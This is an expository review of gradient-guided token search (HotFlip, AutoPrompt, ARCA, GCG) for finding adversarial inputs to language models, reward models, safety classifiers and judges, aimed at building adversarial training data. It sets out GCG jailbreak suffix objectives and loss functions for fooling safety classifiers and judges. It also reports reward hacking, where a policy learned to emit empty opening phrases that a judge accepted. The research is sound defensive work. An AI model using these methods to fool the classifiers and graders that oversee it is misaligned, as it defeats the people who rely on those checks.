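# Gradient-guided token search as a source of adversarial training data

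## What is token search, and why train a model on what it finds?

Token search is a family of automated methods for finding text that makes a language model give a wrong output. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The search replaces tokens in the input, using the model's gradient (the derivative of the output with respect to the input) to estimate which replacements will move the output in a chosen direction. The best-known algorithms are HotFlip, AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG. Developers can also train the model on the inputs these methods find, by pairing each input with the output the model should have given.

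Evaluators, which are learned models that score or classify text, are an obvious candidate for such training. A reward model, for example, gives an answer a single number, which developers use as the target when they train another model by reinforcement learning. A safety classifier sorts text into harmful and harmless. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer.

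Reward models can make mistakes that no person would make. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2, to score two answers to a question about the worst thing about being a graduate student. It gave +28.75 to an answer by GPT-5 and +36.50 to a jumble of fragments in several languages, with the same formatting marker repeated throughout. The jumble is an *adversarial example*, an input built to make a model give an output that is wrong by the intended standard. The gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% of 800 attempts with one version of the attack and in all 800 with another. This share of attempts is the *attack success rate*. Random tokens never outscored GPT-5's answer and averaged −3.42, so the reward model overrates only particular gibberish,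 which an attacker has to search for.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the whole answer, though, and searched by reinforcement learning without gradients. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested something closer to a few odd tokens. They left a wrong mathematical solution in place and appended strings of one to seven tokens, found by following a model's own predictions of likely next tokens. Omni-Judge, a model built to grade mathematics, then accepted on average 58.1% of the solutions it had correctly rejected. The rate varied widely between models, and was 27.5% for a small Llama model, at most 23% for judges from the Qwen and Gemma families, and zero for two specialised judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) describes a set-up that does use gradients, running GCG on a safety classifier's yes-or-no verdict. The search leaves the harmful text unchanged and alters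 only a *suffix*, a string of tokens at the end.

GCG's suffixes are usually *unnatural strings*, token sequences that no person would write. Researchers measure how unnatural a string is by its *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model gives it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. Li and colleagues report perplexities between 1 and 100 for their own strings and between a million and a hundred million for those of gradient-based attacks. A *natural attack* is an adversarial example in readable language, written by a person or a language model, such as an answer that announces a step-by-step solution and then stops.

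### The training objective

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples paired with the correct output. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $D$ is the distribution of training pairs, each with an input $x$ and its correct output $y$. $T(x)$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make to the input. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each input that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training,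 which adjusts the weights to keep the average loss low under these worst-case changes.

For example, a judge model that grades mathematics might receive a question with a wrong solution, for which the correct output is "No". In a suffix attack, $x+\delta$ means the input $x$ with the suffix $\delta$ appended. The search looks for a suffix that makes "Yes" likely, and the training step then lowers the loss on the input and suffix together, with "No" as the label. The next step repeats this with another input and, ideally, a new search.

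The formula assumes that the label stays correct after the change. This is a safe assumption for images, because $T(x)$ contains only changes too small for a person to notice, but it can fail for text. When Li and colleagues used Omni-Judge's own predictions to supply candidate answers, 526 candidates turned a "No" into a "Yes", but 491 of them contained the reference answer, so accepting them was correct. Training on all 526 with the label "No" would have taught the judge to reject correct answers.

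### Why the inner problem is easy for images and hard for text

A pixel's brightness can change by any amount. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the allowed set if necessary, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure 100,000 times from random points around the same image, and the final losses clustered tightly, so one run seems to get about as close to the worst case as gradient methods can. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) report in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that one to five gradient computations are enough to attack an image model, which makes it practical to generate a new attack at every training step. Even so, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept only 46%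 accuracy on small colour photographs under their strongest attacks, compared with 89% on handwritten digits.

A model turns each token into a vector of numbers. The gradient gives the direction in which to move that vector, but a slightly moved vector almost never matches any token, so the search has to switch to a different token altogether. Because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, it is a rough guide to the effect of a switch, and the algorithm must run the model on many candidates to see which of them help.

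There are also far too many candidates to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 90 possible 20-token suffixes. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an exhaustive search on ten reward models, but only of single-token answers, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. According to Jain and colleagues, a standard GCG attack has a budget of 513,000 model evaluations, and such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

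Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid token search during training by perturbing the token vectors directly, as if they were pixels. By their count, this takes 20 passes through the model per adversarial example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, which runs GCG inside the training loop. The perturbed vectors don't correspond to any text, so experiments are needed to tell whether a model trained on them resists attacks made of real tokens.

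The difficulty of the inner problem also weakens the objective's guarantee. If the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack works. But a token search returns only the worst input it found within its budget, and after the model is trained on that input, others nearby may still produce a higher loss.

The compute needed for the search also explains why much adversarial data is *static*, meaning that a developer collects the examples once and does not update them while the model trains. An example is a set of ten thousand suffixes found against last month's classifier. *Online data* comes from repeating the search against the current weights during training, as the min-max objective requires. An *adaptive attack* is used in testing. The attacker knows the defence and runs a new search against the finished model. If the defence includes a filter for improbable text, the attacker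 adds a fluency term to the search. Without such a test, a low attack success rate may only mean that the old strings have stopped working.

### Who finds an evaluator's errors

A mistaken evaluator does limited harm while it grades ordinary text, but it can do more when something optimises against it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an example by accident, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy (the model that reinforcement learning adjusts) with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Without being given an attack, the policy had learned to produce bare opening phrases with no reasoning after them, and the judge marked these correct. Li and colleagues saw similar collapses with a smaller Qwen judge, in five of ten training runs on one set of mathematics problems and three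 of ten on another.

A user trying to get past a safety classifier is a different kind of opponent. The user wants one particular text to get through, can submit anything, and doesn't need whatever they add to that text to make sense.

This difference matters for the choice of training data. Li and colleagues argue that a real policy would never sample the high-perplexity strings that gradient search produces, so these strings are poor evidence of the errors a policy will exploit. Reinforcement learning did produce gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the graduate-student question, but they passed the policy's output through a fixed scrambling of its tokens before the reward model scored it, and they switched off the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point. Their experiment shows that the errors exist and that a score alone is enough to find them, but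 not that ordinary training would find them. So the argument against unnatural strings has some force for reward models but rather little for classifiers that receive whatever a user types.

Besides token search, adversarial data can come from people or from language models. Attacks written by people (red-teaming) are readable and varied but slow to collect. Jain and colleagues mixed such prompts into the training of a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and suffixes found by token search still succeeded at least 95% of the time. This is weak evidence against human data, because the same models complied with 89% or more of the harmful requests without any suffix. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents Adv-RM, which trains a language model to produce answers that one reward model scores highly and another does not. Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method: they had a model write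 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these as wrong answers. The sources can overlap. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) lists attack phrases of one to four words, many of them real English words in combinations that nobody would use. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) summarises that work as showing that appending such phrases can push a judge's score to the maximum whatever the quality of the text. The advantage of token search is that it uses the model's own gradients to target that model's errors, without anyone needing to know in advance what those errors look like.

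Whether that makes for good training data depends on three questions. Does training on unnatural strings teach a model anything beyond how to recognise them? How does a perplexity filter, which rejects text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, change the need for such data? And does the model's added robustness extend to natural attacks, which it did not see in training?

### Refusal as a stand-in for a verdict

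Most experiments on these questions trained chat models rather than evaluators, and measured whether the model refuses harmful requests. There is some reason to treat the two as alike, since a refusal amounts to a yes-or-no verdict on the request. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can predict a refusal from a chat model's hidden states (its internal activations) with high accuracy. Li and colleagues similarly describe a judge's verdict as a linear function of one hidden state. The refusal classifier learned from harmful prompts in one class and harmless prompts in the other, so it may partly detect harmful prompts instead of the decision to refuse. That would make it even more similar to a safety classifier.

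Attacks on classifiers and chat models have different targets. An attack on a classifier raises the loss on the correct label and can succeed with any wrong label. An attack on a chat model, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out, usually searches for an input that makes one particular harmful reply likely. Training then raises the probability of a safe reply and lowers that of the harmful one. A chat model can meet this objective by refusing everything. When Jain and colleagues trained a model towards refusals and away from harmful replies, it repeated the same token over and over for almost every prompt. Developers therefore add ordinary requests to the training data. An evaluator's training data normally contains both verdicts already, but an evaluator can still become too strict.

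Success is also harder to measure on a chat model, because someone has to judge whether a long reply really complies with the request. In large experiments, the judge is usually a language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a check of 6,642 replies to harmful requests, all of which one automatic judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, human labellers agreed in 1,437 cases. (The printed percentages are reversed, but the distribution of the labellers' scores fits the counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance on average. The errors favoured some attacks over others. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful, gained a good deal from them. A fall in attack success rate on a chat model can therefore reflect a change in the model's style that affects the judge's verdicts. An evaluator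 with known labels is easier to test, because a harmful text is still harmful after someone appends a suffix to it, so a verdict of "harmless" counts as an error without a second judge.

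## How do HotFlip, AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG find an input that changes a model's output?

HotFlip, AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG all replace one token at a time, then repeat the process on the new text. They differ mainly in which positions they consider and how thoroughly they check the gradient's estimate before replacing a token.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The vector that a model looks up for a token is the token's *embedding*. Let $S$ be a number that the attacker wants to raise, such as the score that a reward model gives a wrong answer. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the token now in some position, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of $S$ with respect to the embedding in that position. Close to $e_{\text{old}}$, the score is roughly a straight-line function of the embedding:

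$$S(e_{\text{new}}) \approx S(e_{\text{old}}) + g\cdot(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

The last term is the estimated effect of the swap. Since $g\cdot e_{\text{old}}$ is the same for every replacement, the algorithm can rank tokens by $g\cdot e_{\text{new}}$ alone.

The attacker needs only one forward pass (running the model on the text) and one backward pass (working back from the output to the gradient) to compute $g$ for every position. The attacker then multiplies $g$ by the table of embeddings to rank the whole vocabulary at each position. Testing every swap directly in a 20-token suffix, with a vocabulary of 32,000, would take 640,000 forward passes for a single step.

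Several papers write the same estimate with *one-hot vectors*, which have an entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a one for the current token and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the current token's embedding, so by the chain rule the gradient for token $b$'s entry is $g\cdot e_b$. The two forms rank tokens identically, although *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that a model handles badly, lists GCG's one-hot gradients as a difference from AutoPrompt.

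The estimate can still be wrong. For example, a toy scoring model reads a single token with embedding $(x, y)$ and gives it the score $S = 0.5x - 1.5y + 0.5xy$. The current token is at $(1, 0)$, where the score is 0.5 and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$.

| Candidate | Embedding | Change of embedding | Estimated change in score | True change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | −2.0 |
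| B | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C | (−1, −2) | (−2, −2) | 1.0 | 3.0 |

An algorithm that uses only the estimate picks B and gains 1.0. If it instead runs the model on the top two candidates and compares their real scores, it picks C and gains 3.0. The estimate is wrong because the $xy$ term makes the slope in each direction depend on the other coordinate. However, forward passes can only correct the ranking among the candidates the model is run on. A fourth token at $(5, 3)$ would raise the score by 5.0, but the algorithm would never test it because the token's estimated change is −1.0.

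Something similar happens in real models. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses token search to find text that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model, reports that the top of GCG's gradient ranking held more than its share of the swaps that actually helped. Across the middle of the ranking, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly, so a swap's position there carried little information. The gradient estimate also favoured certain common tokens and persistently undervalued others. It is therefore useful for shortlisting swaps but much less useful for choosing among those on the shortlist.

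### From flipped characters to shared triggers

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads news reports character by character and sorts them into four topics. Their objective is to raise the loss $J(x, y)$ on the correct topic $y$. With $x_{ij}$ as the one-hot vector for character $j$ of word $i$, the estimated effect of flipping character $a$ to $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

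HotFlip chooses the flip with the largest estimated increase in loss over all positions and characters. It treats an insertion or deletion as a run of flips, because every later character in the word moves by one place. It divides the estimate for each run by the length of the combined change vector, so that longer runs aren't favored just because they contain more flips.

One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip uses *beam search*. At each step, it extends each altered text by another flip and keeps the $b$ most promising results. It scores a sequence of flips by adding their estimated changes in loss, and recomputes the gradient after each flip. For $r$ flips, this takes about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing every loss exactly would take about $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. With a beam of 10, 20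 flips, 200 characters and 70 symbols, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while computing every loss exactly would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

HotFlip compares possible flips by their estimated losses rather than their true losses, and the estimates were good enough on this classifier. With a beam width of 10 and at most 10% of the characters changed, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the texts with at least 90% confidence. People could still read the altered texts. The median accuracy of human labellers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. The method was also fast enough for Ebrahimi and colleagues to train the classifier on its output.

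Swapping whole words was harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct label as well as the model's prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common function words. Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

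HotFlip runs a new search for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for one short string, a *trigger*, that causes the same error on any input. Their search tries to lower the average loss on the wrong target label over a whole dataset. It averages the gradient over a batch of texts, uses it to shortlist tokens for each position in the trigger, and chooses among them with a beam search that compares the actual losses on the batch. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

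Shin, Razeghi and colleagues turned this search to a different purpose. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, wanted to find out what a language model already knows, so they searched for triggers that make it answer correctly. They used masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text. AutoPrompt places the input, the trigger tokens and a blank in a fixed template and reads the verdict from the blank:

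$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

Here $V_y$ is a set of words that stand for label $y$, such as several words of praise for a positive review. The objective is to make the correct label as likely as possible. To update a trigger token, AutoPrompt builds a candidate set from the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated gain:

$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k}\left[\, e_w \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}})\,\right]$$

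It then runs the model with each of the $k$ candidates, as in the toy example, and keeps the one that gives the highest probability. Most of the experiments use a $k$ between 10 and 100. AutoPrompt checks the candidates on a different batch of examples from the one that supplied the gradient, which helps avoid tokens that suit only the first batch.

With a trigger found this way, an unmodified RoBERTa model classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The best trigger was a string of unrelated words. Unreadable strings can therefore make a model more accurate as well as less, and whether a search yields adversarial examples depends on its objective.

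### Searching over the output as well

AutoPrompt needs to know in advance which output it wants. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to discover bad outputs that nobody had specified, such as a toxic continuation of a harmless prompt. Their algorithm, ARCA, searches for the prompt $x$ and the output $o$ together:

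$$\max_{x,\,o}\; \phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The function $\phi$ scores how well the pair matches the behaviour of interest, for instance a non-toxic prompt with a toxic output. The second term is the log-probability that the model continues $x$ with $o$, weighted by $\lambda$. Jones and colleagues require $o$ to be the text the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. That condition has no useful gradient, but the log-probability does, and raising it usually makes the condition hold. The condition must hold if $p(o \mid x)$ exceeds one half, because every token of $o$ then has a probability above one half at its position.

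ARCA uses *coordinate ascent*. It goes through the positions of the prompt and the output in turn, changing one token while holding the others fixed. For an output token, the usual gradient estimates how changing the token would affect the probability of later output tokens, but not how likely the model is to write the token itself. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the embedding of output token $i$ affects only the predictions for later tokens. For the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero.

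Jones and colleagues solve this by splitting the log-probability at the position where they want to insert token $v$:

$$\log p(o_{<i}, v, o_{>i} \mid x) = \log p(o_{<i}, v \mid x) + \log p(o_{>i} \mid x, o_{<i}, v)$$

One forward pass gives the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and therefore the exact value of the first term on the right for every $v$. Only the second term, together with $\phi$, needs a linear estimate. ARCA doesn't take this estimate at the current token, as HotFlip and AutoPrompt do. It puts $k$ random tokens $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ in the position one after another and averages the gradients:

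$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v \cdot \nabla_{e_{v_j}}\left[\phi(x, o_{<i}, v_j, o_{>i}) + \lambda \log p(o_{>i} \mid x, o_{<i}, v_j)\right]$$

The algorithm adds the exact term to this average, runs the model on the 32 highest-ranked candidates and keeps the best one. A prompt token has no exact term, so the algorithm ranks its candidates by the averaged estimate alone.

The toy model shows why averaging can help. The gradients at A, B and C average to $(1/6, -4/3)$. The dot products of this average with the three embeddings are −1.33 for A, 1.67 for B and 2.5 for C, which is the correct order. The average reflects the slope in several places instead of one. Averaging doesn't fix every error, though, since the token at $(5, 3)$ would still come last.

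Averaging also helped in experiments. Jones and colleagues fixed three-token toxic outputs and searched for prompts that would make GPT-2, a small early language model, produce them. For the outputs that at least one method could elicit, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs and AutoPrompt in 29%. Because the output was fixed, the exact term could not affect the ranking, so the difference came from averaging. When the search also had to choose the output, ARCA reliably found prompts with toxic continuations and AutoPrompt never did. The experiments used models of 762 million and 6 billion parameters and prompts of a few tokens, so the success rates may not carry over to larger models or longer strings.

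### Candidates at every position

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied token search to chat models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Their algorithm, GCG (for greedy coordinate gradient), leaves the request alone and changes only a suffix. The objective is to lower

$$L(x) = -\log p(t \mid x)$$

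where $x$ is the request with its suffix and $t$ is a target opening for the reply, in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. They left the rest of the reply open because many different replies would count as compliance, and a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. Aiming only at a first word of agreement would be too easy, since a suffix could change the subject and get a cheerful answer to something harmless.

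A step of GCG works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix, which has 20 tokens in the standard set-up.
2. For each position, list the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered texts and make the swap with the lowest true loss.

The lists contain 5,120 possible swaps, so each step tests at most a tenth of them. GCG draws uniformly from each list, so the token ranked 200th is as likely to be tested as the token ranked first. Uniform sampling would be wasteful if the ranking were accurate, but it makes sense given the weaknesses in the ranking that *ADAPT* documents. The 512 candidates don't include the unaltered text, so GCG makes the best swap it has tested even if the loss goes up, which may help it escape a local minimum.

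At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests tokens only there, so it makes no progress if none of them help. GCG spreads its tests over all the positions, which is the only important difference between the two. Zou and colleagues gave both algorithms the same number of steps and tests and measured how often each made a model produce an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

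The gap shrank when any compliant reply counted as a success. GCG then reached 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2, while AutoPrompt reached 95% and 45%. So the choice of algorithm seems to matter most when the target is narrow. An attack on an evaluator has a broad target, since it needs only a different verdict or a higher score. AutoPrompt might therefore do nearly as well as GCG there, but these experiments tested only chat models.

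GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. It rescales the gradient from each request to the same length, adds the gradients together, and picks the swap with the lowest total loss. It starts with one request and adds the next when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which Zou and colleagues found more effective than starting with the full set. A suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. One search can therefore give a developer many training examples, but they all contain the same suffix.

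### Continuous relaxations

GBDA and PEZ use ordinary gradient descent by putting off the choice of tokens. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes GBDA, which gives each position a probability for every token and feeds the model a randomly perturbed blend of embeddings in roughly those proportions. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities, and the attacker then samples real tokens from them until a sample fools the model. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ for writing image prompts. PEZ stores a vector for each position that need not match a real token. At every step it rounds each vector to the nearest token, computes the gradient there and applies it to the unrounded vector, so small movements can add up until the nearest token changes. GBDA cut the accuracy of a BERT news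 classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, but in Zou and colleagues' comparison neither method produced a single exact harmful string. Guo and colleagues' result suggests that methods of this kind work better on classifiers than their record on chat models implies.

### Aiming the search at an evaluator

Wallace and colleagues point out that the loss function is the only part of their search that depends on the task. Attacking an evaluator therefore only requires expressing its error as a differentiable loss.

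For a reward model $r$, a question $q$, a good answer $a^+$ and a bad answer $a^-$ with suffix $\delta$, that number is the reward gap:

$$r(q,\, a^- + \delta) - r(q,\, a^+)$$

The attacker adds a suffix to the bad answer so that the reward model scores it above the good answer. The good answer's score doesn't depend on the suffix, so it drops out of the gradient and is used only to decide when to stop the search. If the suffix goes into the question instead, it affects both scores, and the search needs the gradient of the difference between them.

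A safety classifier produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each class. Guo and colleagues use a margin loss that fits this case. For a harmful text with logits $z_{\text{harmful}}$ and $z_{\text{harmless}}$, it is

$$\max\left(z_{\text{harmful}} - z_{\text{harmless}} + \kappa,\; 0\right)$$

The attacker lowers this loss, which reaches zero when the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. With a small $\kappa$, the search stops at inputs that barely cross the decision boundary, and raising $\kappa$ makes it continue until the classifier is confidently wrong.

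For a judge that answers "Yes" or "No", the attacker can raise $\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$ at the position of the verdict. If several tokens express the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "yes", the attacker can add up their probabilities, as AutoPrompt does. For a judge that gives a grade from 1 to 10, the attacker can raise the average grade weighted by the model's probabilities, which also has a gradient.

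A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict is harder to attack, because the reasoning changes with the suffix and a gradient can't pass through the choice of each token. An attacker could fix one piece of reasoning and search for a suffix that makes both it and the wrong verdict likely, as GCG does with its target opening. ARCA could in principle search for the reasoning too, but Jones and colleagues tried it only with outputs of a few tokens. A reward model or classifier produces no text to search over, so ARCA's exact term doesn't apply and only its averaged gradient remains.

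Jones and colleagues accidentally found an attack on an evaluator. They first used a neural toxicity classifier as part of $\phi$, and the search returned texts that fooled the classifier without being toxic. They don't report how often this happened, but they replaced the classifier with a simpler score that adds up a fixed toxicity value for each token. The search found the classifier's errors just by raising a score, as did the policy that Zhao and colleagues trained against a judge.

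### What a search costs

A step of GCG in the standard set-up runs the model on 512 candidates and computes one gradient, which makes 513 evaluations. Over 500 steps this comes to 256,500. The figure of 513,000 that Jain and colleagues give is for a search against two models at once, and it matches this count exactly:

$$500 \times (512 + 1) \times 2 = 513{,}000$$

A single evaluator needs half as many. Finding ten thousand suffixes with separate full-length searches would take about 2.6 billion evaluations. The real number could be much lower, because every forward pass produces the evaluator's verdict, so searches can often stop early.

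ARCA needs less compute per run. It computes 32 gradients and tests 32 candidates for each token, and it makes at most 50 rounds through a three-token prompt and a two-token output, for a total of up to about 16,000 evaluations. No run took more than a minute on one graphics processor. Most of the difference comes from the shorter strings, and the models were small, so these figures are weak evidence about which algorithm would need less compute on a modern evaluator.

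Testing candidates takes nearly all of GCG's computation, so a faster gradient can save only a little. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that replaces the backward pass with a gradient predicted from the model's internal activations during a forward pass. It still chooses the final swap by its true loss. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, removing it from a step with 512 tests saves less than 1% of the computation. The method can reduce computation substantially only with far fewer tests per step.

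*GlitchMiner* avoids testing large batches of candidates by considering only tokens whose embeddings are close to the current one, where the linear estimate is most accurate. This restriction also excludes distant tokens, like C in the toy example, which may change the output most. For adversarial training data, the useful measure of search speed is the number of model evaluations per successful example, counting evaluations from failed searches.

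### Why the results are unreadable

None of the basic objectives includes a term for readability. GCG's loss depends only on the probability of the target reply, and the reward gap depends only on two scores. If a fragment of program code raises the score slightly more than an ordinary English word does, the algorithm picks the fragment.

Readable strings are also extremely rare. If about 50 tokens could readably continue the text at each position, roughly 10^34 of the 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes would be readable. Moving between readable suffixes one swap at a time is difficult, because changing a single word usually spoils a sensible phrase, and reaching a different one may take several changes at once. The search passes through unreadable text, and nothing steers it back to readable text.

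How natural the prompts are depends partly on the model under attack. Jones and colleagues found that, with the same objective, ARCA produced more natural prompts when searching against GPT-J than against the smaller GPT-2, with a log-perplexity 0.6 to 5 points lower. They compared only two models, and many of the prompts were still gibberish. To get readable text reliably, an attacker has to optimize for it, for example by adding a fluency term to the objective as Guo and colleagues did.

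Unreadable strings have a practical advantage as training data because they seldom change the correct label. Readable swaps often do, which is why Ebrahimi and colleagues needed so many restrictions on words. Wallace and colleagues had to ban words that express a sentiment, because their search could otherwise have turned a negative review positive by adding "amazing". Adding unrelated fragments after a faulty proof doesn't repair the proof, so a developer can normally keep the original label without reading every example. The main exception is a suffix that happens to contain the right answer. If the question has a short reference answer, a simple text search will find most of these suffixes.

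## What errors does search expose in reward models, classifiers and judges?

Researchers have found serious errors in reward models and judges, mostly with searches that don't use gradients. In these searches, they have trained language models by reinforcement learning to write high-scoring text, scored every possible one-token answer, and built phrases word by word. Gradient-guided search has been used for longer on classifiers, but mostly on ones that sort film reviews and news reports rather than detect harmful text.

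The results also depend on what the attacker may change. If a string replaces the whole answer, an evaluator that accepts it has approved an answer with no content. The attack usually succeeds less often when the attacker appends the string to a wrong answer, which remains in the evaluator's input.

### Reward models

Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answers, trained a language model as the attacker and gave it only the reward model's scores, not its gradients. A language model starts out writing ordinary language and tends to stay close to it, so they put a fixed mapping between the attacker and the reward model. The mapping turns the token numbers in the attacker's answer into different tokens, and the reward model scores the result.

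The attacker's output passes to the reward model through one of two mappings. The *identity mapping* keeps the token numbers that the attacker, Qwen3-8B, produces but looks them up in the reward model's vocabulary, where they stand for unrelated tokens. The *random permutation* uses an attacker with the same vocabulary as the reward model and swaps each ordinary token for another according to a fixed shuffle. In both cases, a sensible answer from the attacker reaches the reward model as gibberish.

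Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the attacker wrote eight answers, and the algorithm compared the reward $R_i$ of each mapped answer with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}$$

The update makes the attacker more likely to write the tokens in that answer if $A_i$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The attacker gradually learns which of its tokens turn into fragments that the reward model scores highly.

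Zhang and colleagues then tested the attacker on 100 new prompts, with eight answers to each. The prompts covered creative writing, opinions, random choices and facts. For comparison, they scored GPT-5's answers and strings of 2,048 random tokens. They ran the whole experiment on two reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

| Text | Mean reward, Llama model | Share above GPT-5, Llama model | Mean reward, Qwen model | Share above GPT-5, Qwen model |
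|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

None of the 800 random token strings beat GPT-5's answers on the Llama model, which puts the true share below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. The reward model therefore doesn't simply give arbitrary scores to gibberish. Before any training, the permuted answers averaged −18.15 and only nine of the 800 beat GPT-5's, so the scrambling doesn't explain the scores either.

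High-scoring strings could be too rare to show up in 800 draws and still be far too numerous for anyone to train on them all. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^10,000 strings of this length.

The high scores also depend on the answer's length. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the identity-mapping answers and rescored them with the Llama model, the first 1,792 tokens received a mean reward of about +7, well below GPT-5's, while the full 2,048 received more than +30. No short opening fragment receives the high reward by itself. The attacker could write at most 2,048 tokens in training, so it may have learned a pattern that scores highly only at that limit.

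*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer, using ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Because this search is exhaustive, it can't miss any one-token answer, whereas reinforcement learning can. Many of the highest-scoring answers were sensible, but the models differed a great deal. The smallest model put "love" near the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. Another from the same developer put "freedom" at the top and many fragments of program code at the bottom. Both gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, possibly because such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data.

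Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This still held in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question, after controlling for how positive each word is. A reward model should not score a word higher just because it is common, so this bias is probably left over from the language model it was built on.

The paper also compares the models' rankings with a ranking of over 7,000 things, people and concepts, based on pairwise votes by more than 12,000 visitors to a website. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models agreed with the human ranking at 0.29 on average and with each other at 0.55. The voters weren't a representative sample, so their disagreement with the models is weak evidence of error. The disagreement between models is stronger evidence, because developers trained them for much the same purpose and two different orders can't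 both be right.

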